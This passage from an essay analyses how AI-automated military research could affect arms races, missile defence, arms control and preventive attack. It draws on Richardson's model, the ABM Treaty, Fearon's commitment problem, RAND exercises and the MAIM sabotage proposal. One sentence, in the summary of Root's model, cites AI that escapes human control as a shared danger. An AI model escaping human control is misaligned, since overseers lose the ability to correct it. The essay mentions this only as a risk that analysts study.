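- **Everything becomes five times faster.** Both *ab* and *kl* grow 25-fold, so the race is still stable and still ends at 100 units. But it gets there five times sooner. The talks that led to the first American-Soviet arms agreements lasted about two and a half years, from 1969 to 1972. If both sides started with nothing, they would have built 22 percent of their final arsenals in that time at the original speed, and 71 percent at the faster one.
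- **Only the reactions become three times faster.** With *k* and *l* at 0.3, *kl* is 0.09, more than twice *ab*. Two countries that had settled at 100 units each would have about 440 each ten years later, and the build-up would keep accelerating.
- **Only one country reacts faster.** If *k* rises to 0.3 but *l* stays at 0.1, the race is still just stable, but the faster country ends up with 500 units and the slower one with 300. The slower country triples its arsenal although nothing about its own behaviour has changed.
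- **Weapons become cheaper.** If cost is the only restraint and weapons cost half as much, *a* and *b* might fall to 0.1. Then *ab* equals *kl*, and both arsenals grow by 10 units a year without limit.

Automated AI research seems more likely to make weapons cheaper than to let countries respond to each other much faster, because testing and manufacturing will still limit how quickly a country can turn a new design into an arsenal. Even if weapons get cheaper, voters may want the money spent on something else, and a government that feels safe may stop building when it could afford more.

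Richardson tested the model on European military spending between 1909 and 1913 and found a very close fit, but he had only four data points. The model's coefficients never change, and its governments cannot plan ahead or negotiate. Richardson acknowledged this, writing that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations can show which changes could make a race unstable, but they are poor at predicting what any government will build.

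### Quality, quantity and intentions

Richardson's model treats all weapons alike. In a 1958 essay on arms races, the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished races in quantity, where each side builds more of the same weapons, from races in quality, where each side tries to invent better ones. Huntington thought races in quantity were more likely to end in war, because they take a growing share of each country's resources and one side may eventually win. In a race in quality, a new invention makes older weapons obsolete, so a country that was behind has a new chance to catch up. Germany got such a chance in 1906, when Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* and made its own large fleet of older battleships much less valuable.

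Huntington's argument suggests that faster research might make war less likely, because no country could stay ahead for long. Short leads in AI are consistent with this. But a shield of tens of thousands of interceptors would require mass production as well as invention. If AI made both cheaper, the leader could produce a new weapon in large numbers before its rival had copied the design. The argument would also fail if one country's research sped up and the other's did not, since the slower country would never get the chance to catch up.

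In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis, another political scientist, examined why countries that only want to be safe so often frighten each other. He argued that the danger depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether a country can tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. Two peaceful countries can protect themselves without alarming each other if defence is easier and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, but each has reason to fear the other if attack is easier and the weapons look alike.

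Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". A shield over a city would make its owner freer to attack if it could stop retaliation. Submarine-launched missiles aimed at cities do little to threaten a rival's nuclear forces if they are not accurate enough to destroy silos.

AI research makes the distinction even harder to draw. A computer cluster used to design satellites today might be used to design interceptors tomorrow, and software for tracking whales could help find submarines. A rival would have to judge by what the other country tests and builds, or assume the worst about all its research.

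### What happened when the superpowers built missile defences

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow. American intelligence agencies also worried that a second network, the Tallinn Line, was a missile defence, but it turned out to be designed against aircraft. The United States responded by developing missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Minuteman III, which carried three, entered service in 1970, about when the Soviet Union finished installing the 64 interceptor launchers around Moscow. The American response was therefore ready in time, and it was much larger than the defence that had helped to prompt it.

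The United States built the new missiles both to overcome Soviet missile defences and to attack more targets with the additional warheads. After a 1972 treaty sharply limited both countries' missile defences, the United States kept adding warheads, and the Soviet Union deployed similar missiles from the mid-1970s. A countermeasure can outlast the original threat because the country has already built the factories and trained the crews.

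*Rivals, But No "Race"* (Wohlstetter, 1974) found that two American defence secretaries had usually underestimated future Soviet forces in their forecasts to Congress. In 49 of 51 forecasts of Soviet weapons whose deployment had not yet visibly started, the middle of the forecast range was lower than what the Soviet Union eventually built. In 42 of them, even the top of the range was too low. This is evidence against the belief, which many people drew from episodes like the one above, that the superpowers were caught in an automatic cycle in which the United States overestimated future Soviet forces every year, built too much and so provoked another round.

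American spending did not follow the theory either. In 1974 prices, the budget for strategic forces fell from more than $19 billion at its peak between 1956 and 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of American strategic weapons peaked at two and a half times its 1972 level. New technology often let the United States buy less, because more accurate missiles could do the same job with smaller warheads, and new weapons replaced older ones.

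Wohlstetter also gave examples of governments making choices that a fixed rule would not predict. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, decided against a large defence of American cities because he expected Soviet missile forces to grow and be able to overwhelm it. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on defences against bombers, partly because planners assumed they would not face ICBMs before the late 1960s. It had more than 8,000 air-defence vehicles in 1959 and less than a seventh as many in 1972. A missile shield designed for today's weapons could become obsolete in the same way.

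This is good evidence that one side's build-up does not always produce an equal or larger reply, but weaker evidence that there was no race. Soviet forces were growing quickly, perhaps in answer to the earlier American lead. The count of American warheads ends in 1972, when missiles with multiple warheads were only beginning to be deployed. Lower total explosive power would not have reassured a Soviet planner whose silos faced more accurate missiles.

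The historical record suggests that faster invention through automated research need not lead to larger arsenals. Governments can decide not to respond to a new weapon if they think a response would fail or cost too much. But forecasters repeatedly underestimated a rival even though satellites could photograph its factories and silos, and they would find it harder to judge research they cannot see.

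### Russia and China after 2002

The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in June 2002. The next day Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons as an answer to American missile defence. They included the Sarmat missile, the Avangard hypersonic glider and the Poseidon underwater drone. Avangard entered service in December 2019, more than 17 years after the American withdrawal.

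Russia had plenty of time to respond to American missile defence. The United States put its first interceptor into a silo in Alaska in 2004 and still has only 44, which could not stop a serious Russian attack. Russia was preparing for the shield that the United States might have one day. Missile defence may not explain the whole programme, because pride and the interests of weapons designers probably played a part too.

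China's build-up is harder to explain by American defences alone. Satellite images showed its new silo fields in 2021, nearly four years before Trump ordered Golden Dome. China may also have wanted protection against more accurate American missiles, or a stronger position in a war over Taiwan. The silos suit all of these purposes, since an attacker must target every silo that might contain a missile, and missiles launched together are harder for a defence system to intercept.

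In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising. New START was the last treaty restricting American and Russian strategic weapons. In September Putin offered to keep observing its main limits for a year after it expired, but warned that placing interceptors in space could end this restraint. In October Russia announced tests of Poseidon and of a nuclear-powered cruise missile, both of which would go around a shield built against ballistic missiles. Russia had been working on both weapons for years before Golden Dome, so the timing of the announcements is better evidence of the message Moscow wanted to send than of a change in its weapons programmes.

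New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a future agreement.

Those six months passed without one. In August Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had not taken up the Russian offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. The newspaper's source said there was no dialogue between the two governments and saw no point in further Russian proposals. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that in late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, argued that talks should have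 started "yesterday" because they would take so long.

The tone improved in November. RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026) reported that the American ambassador to NATO had said a new treaty covering all nuclear powers was possible. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. This falls far short of limiting weapons, and China has long refused to join such limits while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

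*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes how all three countries are trying to strengthen their nuclear forces. The end of New START also makes additions harder to notice. Satellite images show silos, but not how many warheads are inside each missile. The treaty let inspectors check this at bases, although visits stopped during the pandemic and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Each deployed Minuteman III carried one warhead at the last published count, but the missile was designed for three. A rival that cannot inspect the missiles may assume that they already carry the extra warheads.

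### What inspectors can check

Most arms agreements depend on measuring or counting something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked just like it from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from each missile. Experts on both sides could check the result against the same standard.

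No comparable test exists for AI research. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre and measure its electricity use, but could not tell from either whether the computers were designing a medicine or a missile. Inspecting the work itself would expose commercial and military secrets. Even with that access, experts do not yet understand AI models well enough to agree on everything a given model could do. Fujimoto and Benz also point out that AI may change while diplomats are still negotiating.

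Weapons in service are much easier to monitor. Rivals can photograph interceptor silos, detect rocket launches, track satellites and watch the flight tests that an interceptor needs before anyone can rely on it. A country could still try to disguise interceptors as communications satellites, so an agreement might need inspections before launch or close visits by other satellites. But the country would have to disguise the factories and tests as well as thousands of objects in orbit.

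An arms control agreement could leave research unrestricted and still prevent the most dangerous results. Automated research would weaken such an agreement, because a country could legally finish a design and start production soon after withdrawing. But production and testing take years, and a rival can see both.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The best precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A protocol in 1974 reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, while the United States chose to defend a missile base in North Dakota and shut that system down after a few months of operation.

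The treaty banned the development and testing of defences based in space, at sea, in the air or on vehicles, but the negotiators left research out. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Senate that the ban on development began when a country started field-testing a prototype, because the other side could not verify what happened in a laboratory.

They also paid special attention to large radars, which a nationwide defence needed. These were good to limit because they took years to build and were too large to hide. A new early-warning radar had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, so that it would be of little use for guiding interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet Union later admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to demolish it.

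President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He argued that the Cold War was over and that the treaty prevented the United States from developing defences against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. The treaty required six months' notice, so it ended the following June. Russia called the decision a mistake but was too weak to do much in response.

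The six-month notice period for withdrawal was short, but it did little harm because building the interceptors took much longer. If AI sped up production, a new treaty would need a longer notice period, or limits far enough below the dangerous level that a rival would still have time to respond.

### Limits on interceptors, satellites and computing

Pimpale suggests limits on missile interceptors, satellite constellations or the computing power that countries use for military research.

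A limit on ground-based interceptors could allow a defence against a small country while preserving deterrence between large ones. Suppose the United States could have 100 interceptors, as it could under the ABM Treaty from 1974, and each had a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If North Korea attacked with ten warheads, the United States could fire ten interceptors at each and would have a better than 99 percent chance of stopping them all. China has about 600 warheads. Even if a first strike destroyed 95 percent of them, 30 would survive, and there would be about a 90 percent chance that at least one got through. Decoys would help both countries get warheads past the defence. But if a first strike left China with only ten warheads, the same defence would probably stop them all, as it would North Korea's. China might therefore want a lower limit, or a promise that the United States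 would not station more interceptors on ships.

Interceptors in space are harder to limit in this way. With 1,000 in suitable orbits, the United States would have about four within reach of Hami at any moment, too few to stop a large launch. But that number might not be enough to stop even one fast-burning North Korean missile, since the earlier estimate for doing so was about 1,400. A limit low enough to reassure China could therefore make the system useless for its stated purpose. The two sides might find it easier to ban interceptors in space altogether and allow more on land.

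Limits on radar satellites that watch the ground or the ocean would be harder to agree on, because these satellites also help farmers, shipping companies and rescue services, and governments use them to verify arms treaties.

Computing for military research would be hardest of all to limit. Chips are easy to count, but anyone can use them, and a country could move a secret project to a commercial data centre. A limit would also have to be very low to matter, because some useful military work, such as the search for algorithms that Generous and colleagues described, might take only a tiny part of a country's computing power. Such a limit might slow the training of new models more than the use of existing ones.

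Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI, and point instead to confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion through openness without limiting anything. For missile defence, countries could announce tests in advance or invite observers. The Arms Control Association wants nuclear powers to promise to keep any decision to use nuclear weapons under effective human control. It also proposes talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers to stop AI systems' actions from leading to nuclear escalation. These measures would not stop an arms race, but they could give leaders more time if a race made them nervous.

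### Why a leader might sign

Pimpale objects that a country with a clear lead has no reason to accept limits that help only its rival, and that arms treaties have worked only when both sides gave up something similar. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty supports this, since by 2001 Russia could offer little in return for American restraint.

The treaty's origins support a different conclusion. In 1972 the United States had more advanced missile-defence technology than the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union was adding land-based missiles faster. The United States accepted limits on defence partly to get a freeze on missile launchers. The two sides could agree without being equal at everything because each had something the other wanted. A similar exchange is possible now. The United States wants China to accept limits on its growing arsenal, and China wants limits on interceptors.

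The leading country may also doubt that it will stay ahead. With an average lead of seven months, the United States cannot be sure that it will have the better models in 2035, and China might build satellites more cheaply. A limit agreed while the two sides are close protects whichever one falls behind. It also spares the leader the expense of a shield that the rival might overwhelm, and the danger of a frightened rival that keeps its missiles ready to launch within minutes.

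These reasons weaken as the lead grows. A government that expected its AI to improve much faster than its rival's might refuse to sign, or sign and leave later. The rival would know this and might not trust the agreement. The best time to negotiate is therefore while the gap is small and no country has interceptors in orbit. At the end of 2026 both conditions still hold, but Washington and Moscow have not started formal talks, and Beijing has not agreed to join them.

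## Preventive attack, sabotage and resilience

A government that expects to fall behind, and has no treaty to protect it, may consider attacking while it is still strong. Its leaders' belief that a rival's research will soon produce a new weapon could be enough to prompt an attack, so automated research could cause a war years before any weapon it produces enters service.

### The commitment problem

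War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on each side's chances of winning should be able to divide what they are arguing over roughly in proportion to those chances, without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, looked for reasons why they sometimes fail to. One is that even if a rising state sincerely promises to ask for no more than it has now, nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight while the odds are still good. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

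In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and may not expect an attack at all. In 1914 German leaders thought Russia's military power was growing dangerously. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, without invading anyone, and it could not credibly promise to hold back. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war but did not cause the First World War by itself.

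A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how fast a decline has to be. Suppose two states dispute something, such as influence over a region, that is worth 1 per year. The declining state would win a war with probability *p* today and *p′* from next year on. The winner keeps the whole prize for good, and fighting costs the declining state *c*. The number *d* is the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. The most its rival can offer this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the rival will offer only just enough to make fighting pointless. The declining state therefore keeps the peace if:

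1 + *d*(*p′*/(1 − *d*) − *c*) ≥ *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*

The left side is the most it can get by waiting, and the right side is what it expects from attacking now. Dividing by 1 − *d* adds up the value of all the years to come. If *d* is 0.9, the whole future is worth 10 times as much as one year.

With *p* at 0.5 and a negligible cost of war, attacking is worth 5 and waiting is worth 1 + 9*p′*. The state does better by attacking if *p′* is below about 0.44, so a fall of six percentage points in one year is enough. But if its chances fell by four points a year for five years, from 50 to 30 percent, it would never do better by attacking. Each year the rival could offer enough to make up for the coming loss, although in the first year that would take 86 percent of the prize.

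In this model, a moderate cost has little effect, because it also weakens the declining state's position later, when its rival knows that it is reluctant to fight. Raising *c* from 0 to 3 lowers the threshold only from 0.44 to 0.41. But once *c* reaches 4, attacking is worth no more than the 1 that the state can get this year by waiting, so the incentive to attack disappears no matter how far its chances fall. The examples in the table assume that the rival can never leave the state with less than nothing.

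| Chance of winning now | Chance from next year | Cost of war | Value of attacking | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 46 percent | 0 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 50 percent | 40 percent | 0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 50 percent | 30 percent | 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 percent | 30 percent | 100 | −95 | 1.0 |
| 90 percent | 85 percent | 0 | 9.0 | 8.7 |

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In one version of the model, war destroys a share of the prize. If that share is 10 percent, very patient states will fight over a shift in power of more than about 11 percentage points. If it is half or more, no shift is large enough to cause war.

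According to Powell, a first-strike advantage works in a similar way, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Powell also describes a slower route to war, in which a state attacks because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. An expensive arms race could therefore end in war even if neither side was gaining on the other.

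The last row of the table concerns a state that is already far ahead. Its rival must already concede nearly everything, so it has little left to offer when the leader's advantage is about to fade. A leader with a 90 percent chance of winning would be tempted to attack if it expected that chance to fall by just over one percentage point. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash also judged that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from getting one. They still thought preventive war unlikely in absolute terms.

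History supports this caution. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. In 1964 it considered attacking China's nuclear facilities but decided against it, and China tested a bomb that October. Real leaders also have to think about allies, voters and whether an attack would work, so they often accept a decline that would lead to war in the model.

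### When speed is most dangerous

The threat of nuclear retaliation is the best reason to expect peace between the major powers, because retaliation would do an attacker enormous harm. Suppose that harm is 100 in the model, equal to the value of holding the disputed prize for a hundred years. An attacker with even odds would then be tempted only if it thought the chance of retaliation was below 4 percent. Faster research is therefore most dangerous when it both shifts power quickly and makes retaliation unlikely. A country would have a strong reason to act soon if it believed it could disarm its rival this year but expected new decoys or submarines to restore the rival's deterrent in three years. This case is remote because a disarming strike faces technical obstacles.

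Retaliation also limits how much a country loses by falling behind. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that a major war before nuclear weapons was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Fearon concludes that getting AGI first would not give a country enough military advantage over a nuclear power to justify panic or a preventive attack.

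Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that what the winner of the AI race gains depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives. If it does, the winner will not rule the world, though it might win many more proxy wars. If the United States lost the race, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

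If AI threatens nuclear arsenals, Goldstein and Salib expect governments to protect them in dangerous ways. A president might give more people the authority to launch, in case an attack began with an assassination. More countries might build "dead hand" systems like the Soviet one, perhaps set to launch unless someone cancels the order at regular intervals. A desperate government could even threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which no missile defence could prevent.

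Measures such as changing who may order a launch are dangerous, but a government could take them long before it could build a submarine. The less warning it has of a new threat, the more it will have to rely on such measures.

The likelihood of a preventive attack depends on the speed of military research. Goldstein and Salib think a country with AGI could be ready to win a conventional war almost at once, because each data centre would hold the equivalent of millions of weapons scientists. They say little about test ranges and factories. Fearon expects a delay between an idea and its use, since people still have to build the weapon and learn to fight with it. The schedules of real weapons programmes are more consistent with Fearon's view for missiles and satellites, and with Goldstein and Salib's for cyberattacks.

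### Secret research and false alarms

Leaders will have to guess what a rival's laboratories are about to produce. Suppose a country with an even chance of winning a war thinks there is a one in five chance that a rival's secret project will cut its chance of winning to 10 percent next year. Its expected chance next year is 42 percent, below the threshold of 44 percent. In the model, this belief is enough to make an attack attractive, even if the project would not work or does not exist.

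In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) named the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" as the first problem. Drawing on a paper written with Joel Predd, a colleague at RAND, Mitre gave the example of an AI system so good at finding flaws in computer networks that its owner could disable a rival's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. The fifth problem was instability, because what governments believe about AI may matter as much as what it can do. Mitre found some reassurance in the history of military innovation, in which putting a new technology to wide use has usually mattered more than inventing it first.

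A government cannot easily correct a rival's mistake about a secret weapon. Fearon's 1995 article gives an example from 1904, when Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it thought Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning if it struck at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses, but Russia would not have believed Japan if it had merely announced its chances, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it. A government with a new way to break codes would have the same problem, because proving that it worked would show the rival what to fix.

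A government might also bluff about a breakthrough to win concessions and accidentally frighten its rival into attacking. But RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty can make leaders cautious, because few would take a huge risk to prevent a danger they cannot measure.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the 2025 collection that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what anybody else has. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies in effect that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and military programmes are rarely open.

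Better information would not solve the commitment problem. Powell points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted, and moved towards war as it became more certain that it could not satisfy him. Two governments could both know exactly how fast one was overtaking the other and still fail to reach a bargain.

Burdette and Demelash found that the risk of preventive attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be fast and the frontrunner will stay ahead. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, observed that advisers who convince policymakers of AI's power could therefore make war more likely. Keeping policymakers ignorant would not be much safer, since they might then learn about it in the middle of a crisis.

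### RAND's exercises and models

RAND has run a series of exercises, called "Day After AGI", to test how officials might react to a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the participants discuss the crisis and recommend a course of action to the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. In the first turn, American intelligence learns that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has already reached what it considers AGI, and asks the government for support.

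Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required skipping the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a claim of AGI was true and whether any advantage from it would last.

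The result fits the theory well, because participants who saw the same reports reached different conclusions depending on how large and lasting a shift in power they expected. But six runs of a discussion exercise, with no real lives at stake, cannot predict what a real president would do.

Participants in another exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), concluded that much of the work of handling a crisis has to happen before it starts. They wanted fast analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient critical infrastructure and a detailed plan. Without fast analysis, a government might blame a rival for an accident or a criminal attack.

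RAND researchers have also modelled the race mathematically. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, gave two countries a choice between developing AGI carefully and racing. Racing makes a country more likely to be first but imposes a shared cost on both, representing accidents, misuse or war. A country gains by racing against a careful rival if:

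increase in its chance of being first × (value of being first − value of being second) > shared cost

Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 40. Two careful countries each have an even chance of being first, so each expects 70. If one races, its chance of being first rises to 70 percent, which adds 12 to its expected payoff, but racing also imposes a loss on both countries. If that loss is 5 each, the racing country expects 77 and the careful one 53. Both therefore race, and each expects 65, less than the 70 they would expect if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

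If the shared cost is 20, racing against a careful rival yields only 62, so neither country has a reason to start. But a country that expects its rival to race will still race, because it would get 50 by racing and 38 by being careful. Mutual care and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what each country expects of the other. *Nuclear fallacy*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing may go on racing even though both know the technology is unsafe, because each is more afraid that the other will get it first.

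*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND study published in June, added sabotage. In the simplest version of its model, the United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but each would do better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other did. Wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike each made the competition less stable when added to the model. Cooperation became possible only when the model included growing dangers to both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes human control. It took the form of joint efforts to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

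The two studies differ on repeated rounds. Abraham and colleagues found that repetition can support cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. A country that cheats then loses years of those benefits when its rival starts racing too. The difference suggests that the results depend heavily on the modeller's choice of payoffs. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries agree on the risks and rewards, but participants in the Two Moonshots exercise disagreed about them.

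### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In Root's model, mutual sabotage is a bad outcome, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of it could keep the peace. They call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and apply it to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country will see a rival's attempt to monopolise superintelligence as a threat to its survival. If the rival lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Other countries would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, by means ranging from secretly sabotaging a model's training to physically damaging data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason to attempt a monopoly. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous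 AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with China.

The commitment problem explains why sabotage is tempting. Full-scale war against a nuclear power would do the attacker far too much harm, but a cyberattack on a data centre takes few resources and may never be traced. Karl Mueller, a RAND strategist, notes in the 2025 collection that when an attack requires so little, even a small chance of success may justify it. Sabotage can also slow a shift in power, which is what the declining state needs. If the American lead is seven months, an operation that delayed American developers by three months would reduce it to four.

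Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mazarr later summarised their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

**Progress is hard to observe.** The critics doubt that intelligence on a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a country could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so it would not have to rely on spies alone. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that China should be treated as a capable actor with advanced espionage that will watch American AI closely. It is reasonable to expect this of commercial laboratories with thousands of employees, but less so of a small military project that uses a finished model to design weapons, because such a project might need few people and little computing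 power.

**Red lines are vague.** AI improves in many small steps, and Mazarr sees no obvious point at which a rival should attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would distinguish ordinary AI from destabilising projects, especially those in which AI improves itself with little human involvement. But that distinction is hard to draw in practice. Anthropic estimated that its model led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in September 2026, and it is unclear whether a rival should object at 50 percent, at 90 or only at 100.

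**Escalation is likely.** Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A country might also finish its superintelligence before an attack and use it to block the strike. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, ready to strike on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the danger by preferring cyberattacks to bombs, placing large data centres far from cities, and making the order of escalation clear in advance. These precautions would save lives in an attack, but they would not help a government judge whether its evidence is strong enough to order one.

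The two sides also disagree about whether MAIM is comparable to nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that mutual assured destruction was counterintuitive too, since it used a terrible threat to discourage escalation. Mazarr replies that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to do so. Mazarr has the better argument on this point, because a saboteur has to act before the project succeeds and can't wait to be sure, as leaders with a second-strike force can.

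Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation rather than advocating attacks. They think this situation may soon exist because states already have the means and the motive to threaten each other's AI projects. They contrast this with earlier proposals to seize a monopoly or to have a private group use advanced AI to destroy the world's AI chips. The distinction is fair, but they also recommend ways to make the threat of sabotage work better, and a government could read those as advice.

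MAIM assumes that superintelligence would lead to military dominance so quickly that a rival could not wait to see weapons before acting. That may be true of cyberattacks, but it is much less convincing for a missile shield that takes three to five years to build, because a rival could let the AI project continue and respond once it saw the interceptors.

Sabotage might also leave the attacker knowing less about its rival's programme. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium, and outsiders discovered how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. A country whose data centre failed without explanation would likewise have good reason to hide the next one.

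### Preparing to ride it out

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND in April, starts from the possibility that nobody can control when AGI arrives or who gets it first. It proposes that the United States prepare to survive the transition whatever course it takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little, and would develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they change. Frelinger and Mueller took the idea from developments that stabilised the Cold War, when secure forces gave each superpower less reason to fear a surprise attack.

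Mueller's earlier chapter in the 2025 collection describes what such protection could involve. A country can intercept attacks, hide its facilities, strengthen them, or keep enough spare capacity, including in allied countries, that losing one site does not matter much. Protecting a building from missiles, software from hackers, and researchers from bribery or assassination requires very different work. Protection is also expensive, a country has to pay for it before any attack, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected.

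Threatening to retaliate may be cheaper, because the United States already pays for a military that can fight China. But it has to know who was responsible, and a cyberattack or an unexplained fire at a power station may leave that uncertain. Mueller's third option is to make the status quo more attractive, for instance by sharing technology or being more open about research, so that a rival benefits from American AI and has less reason to destroy it. Mueller points out that China may not want to attack, since it could let American companies take the risks, then copy their results and concentrate on using AI.

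MAIM and AGI Rideout lead to opposite advice about protecting data centres. Under MAIM, peace depends on each side being able to sabotage the other, so a data centre in a bunker is a threat because its owner could race ahead without fear of sabotage. AGI Rideout bases peace on neither side gaining from an attack, in which case the bunker reduces tension. Protecting data centres could have both effects, reassuring a country's own leaders while alarming its rival's, particularly if the country also hides the sites. Spare capacity in several known places would cause less alarm than one secret site.

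The second part of AGI Rideout depends more directly on the speed of military research. Suppose a rival needs three years to build a new weapon, and the United States notices after one year and needs four more to respond. It would be exposed for two years. If the United States had already designed the response, tested the main parts and reserved factory space, it might need only two years to respond and be ready when the rival's weapon was. Faster research would help because a government could use AI to design responses to many threats at once, even if it never needed most of them.

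AGI Rideout therefore assumes that the defender's preparations can keep pace with the attacker's research. It works best against weapons that take years to build. The United States might have no time to respond to an attack that exists only as software, and would then have to rely on systems that were already secure or could keep working after some of them failed.

Mazarr suggests a related strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch other countries' progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its whole society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and thinks many discoveries will take years to become military advantages. If so, power would shift in steps small enough for governments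 to bargain over.

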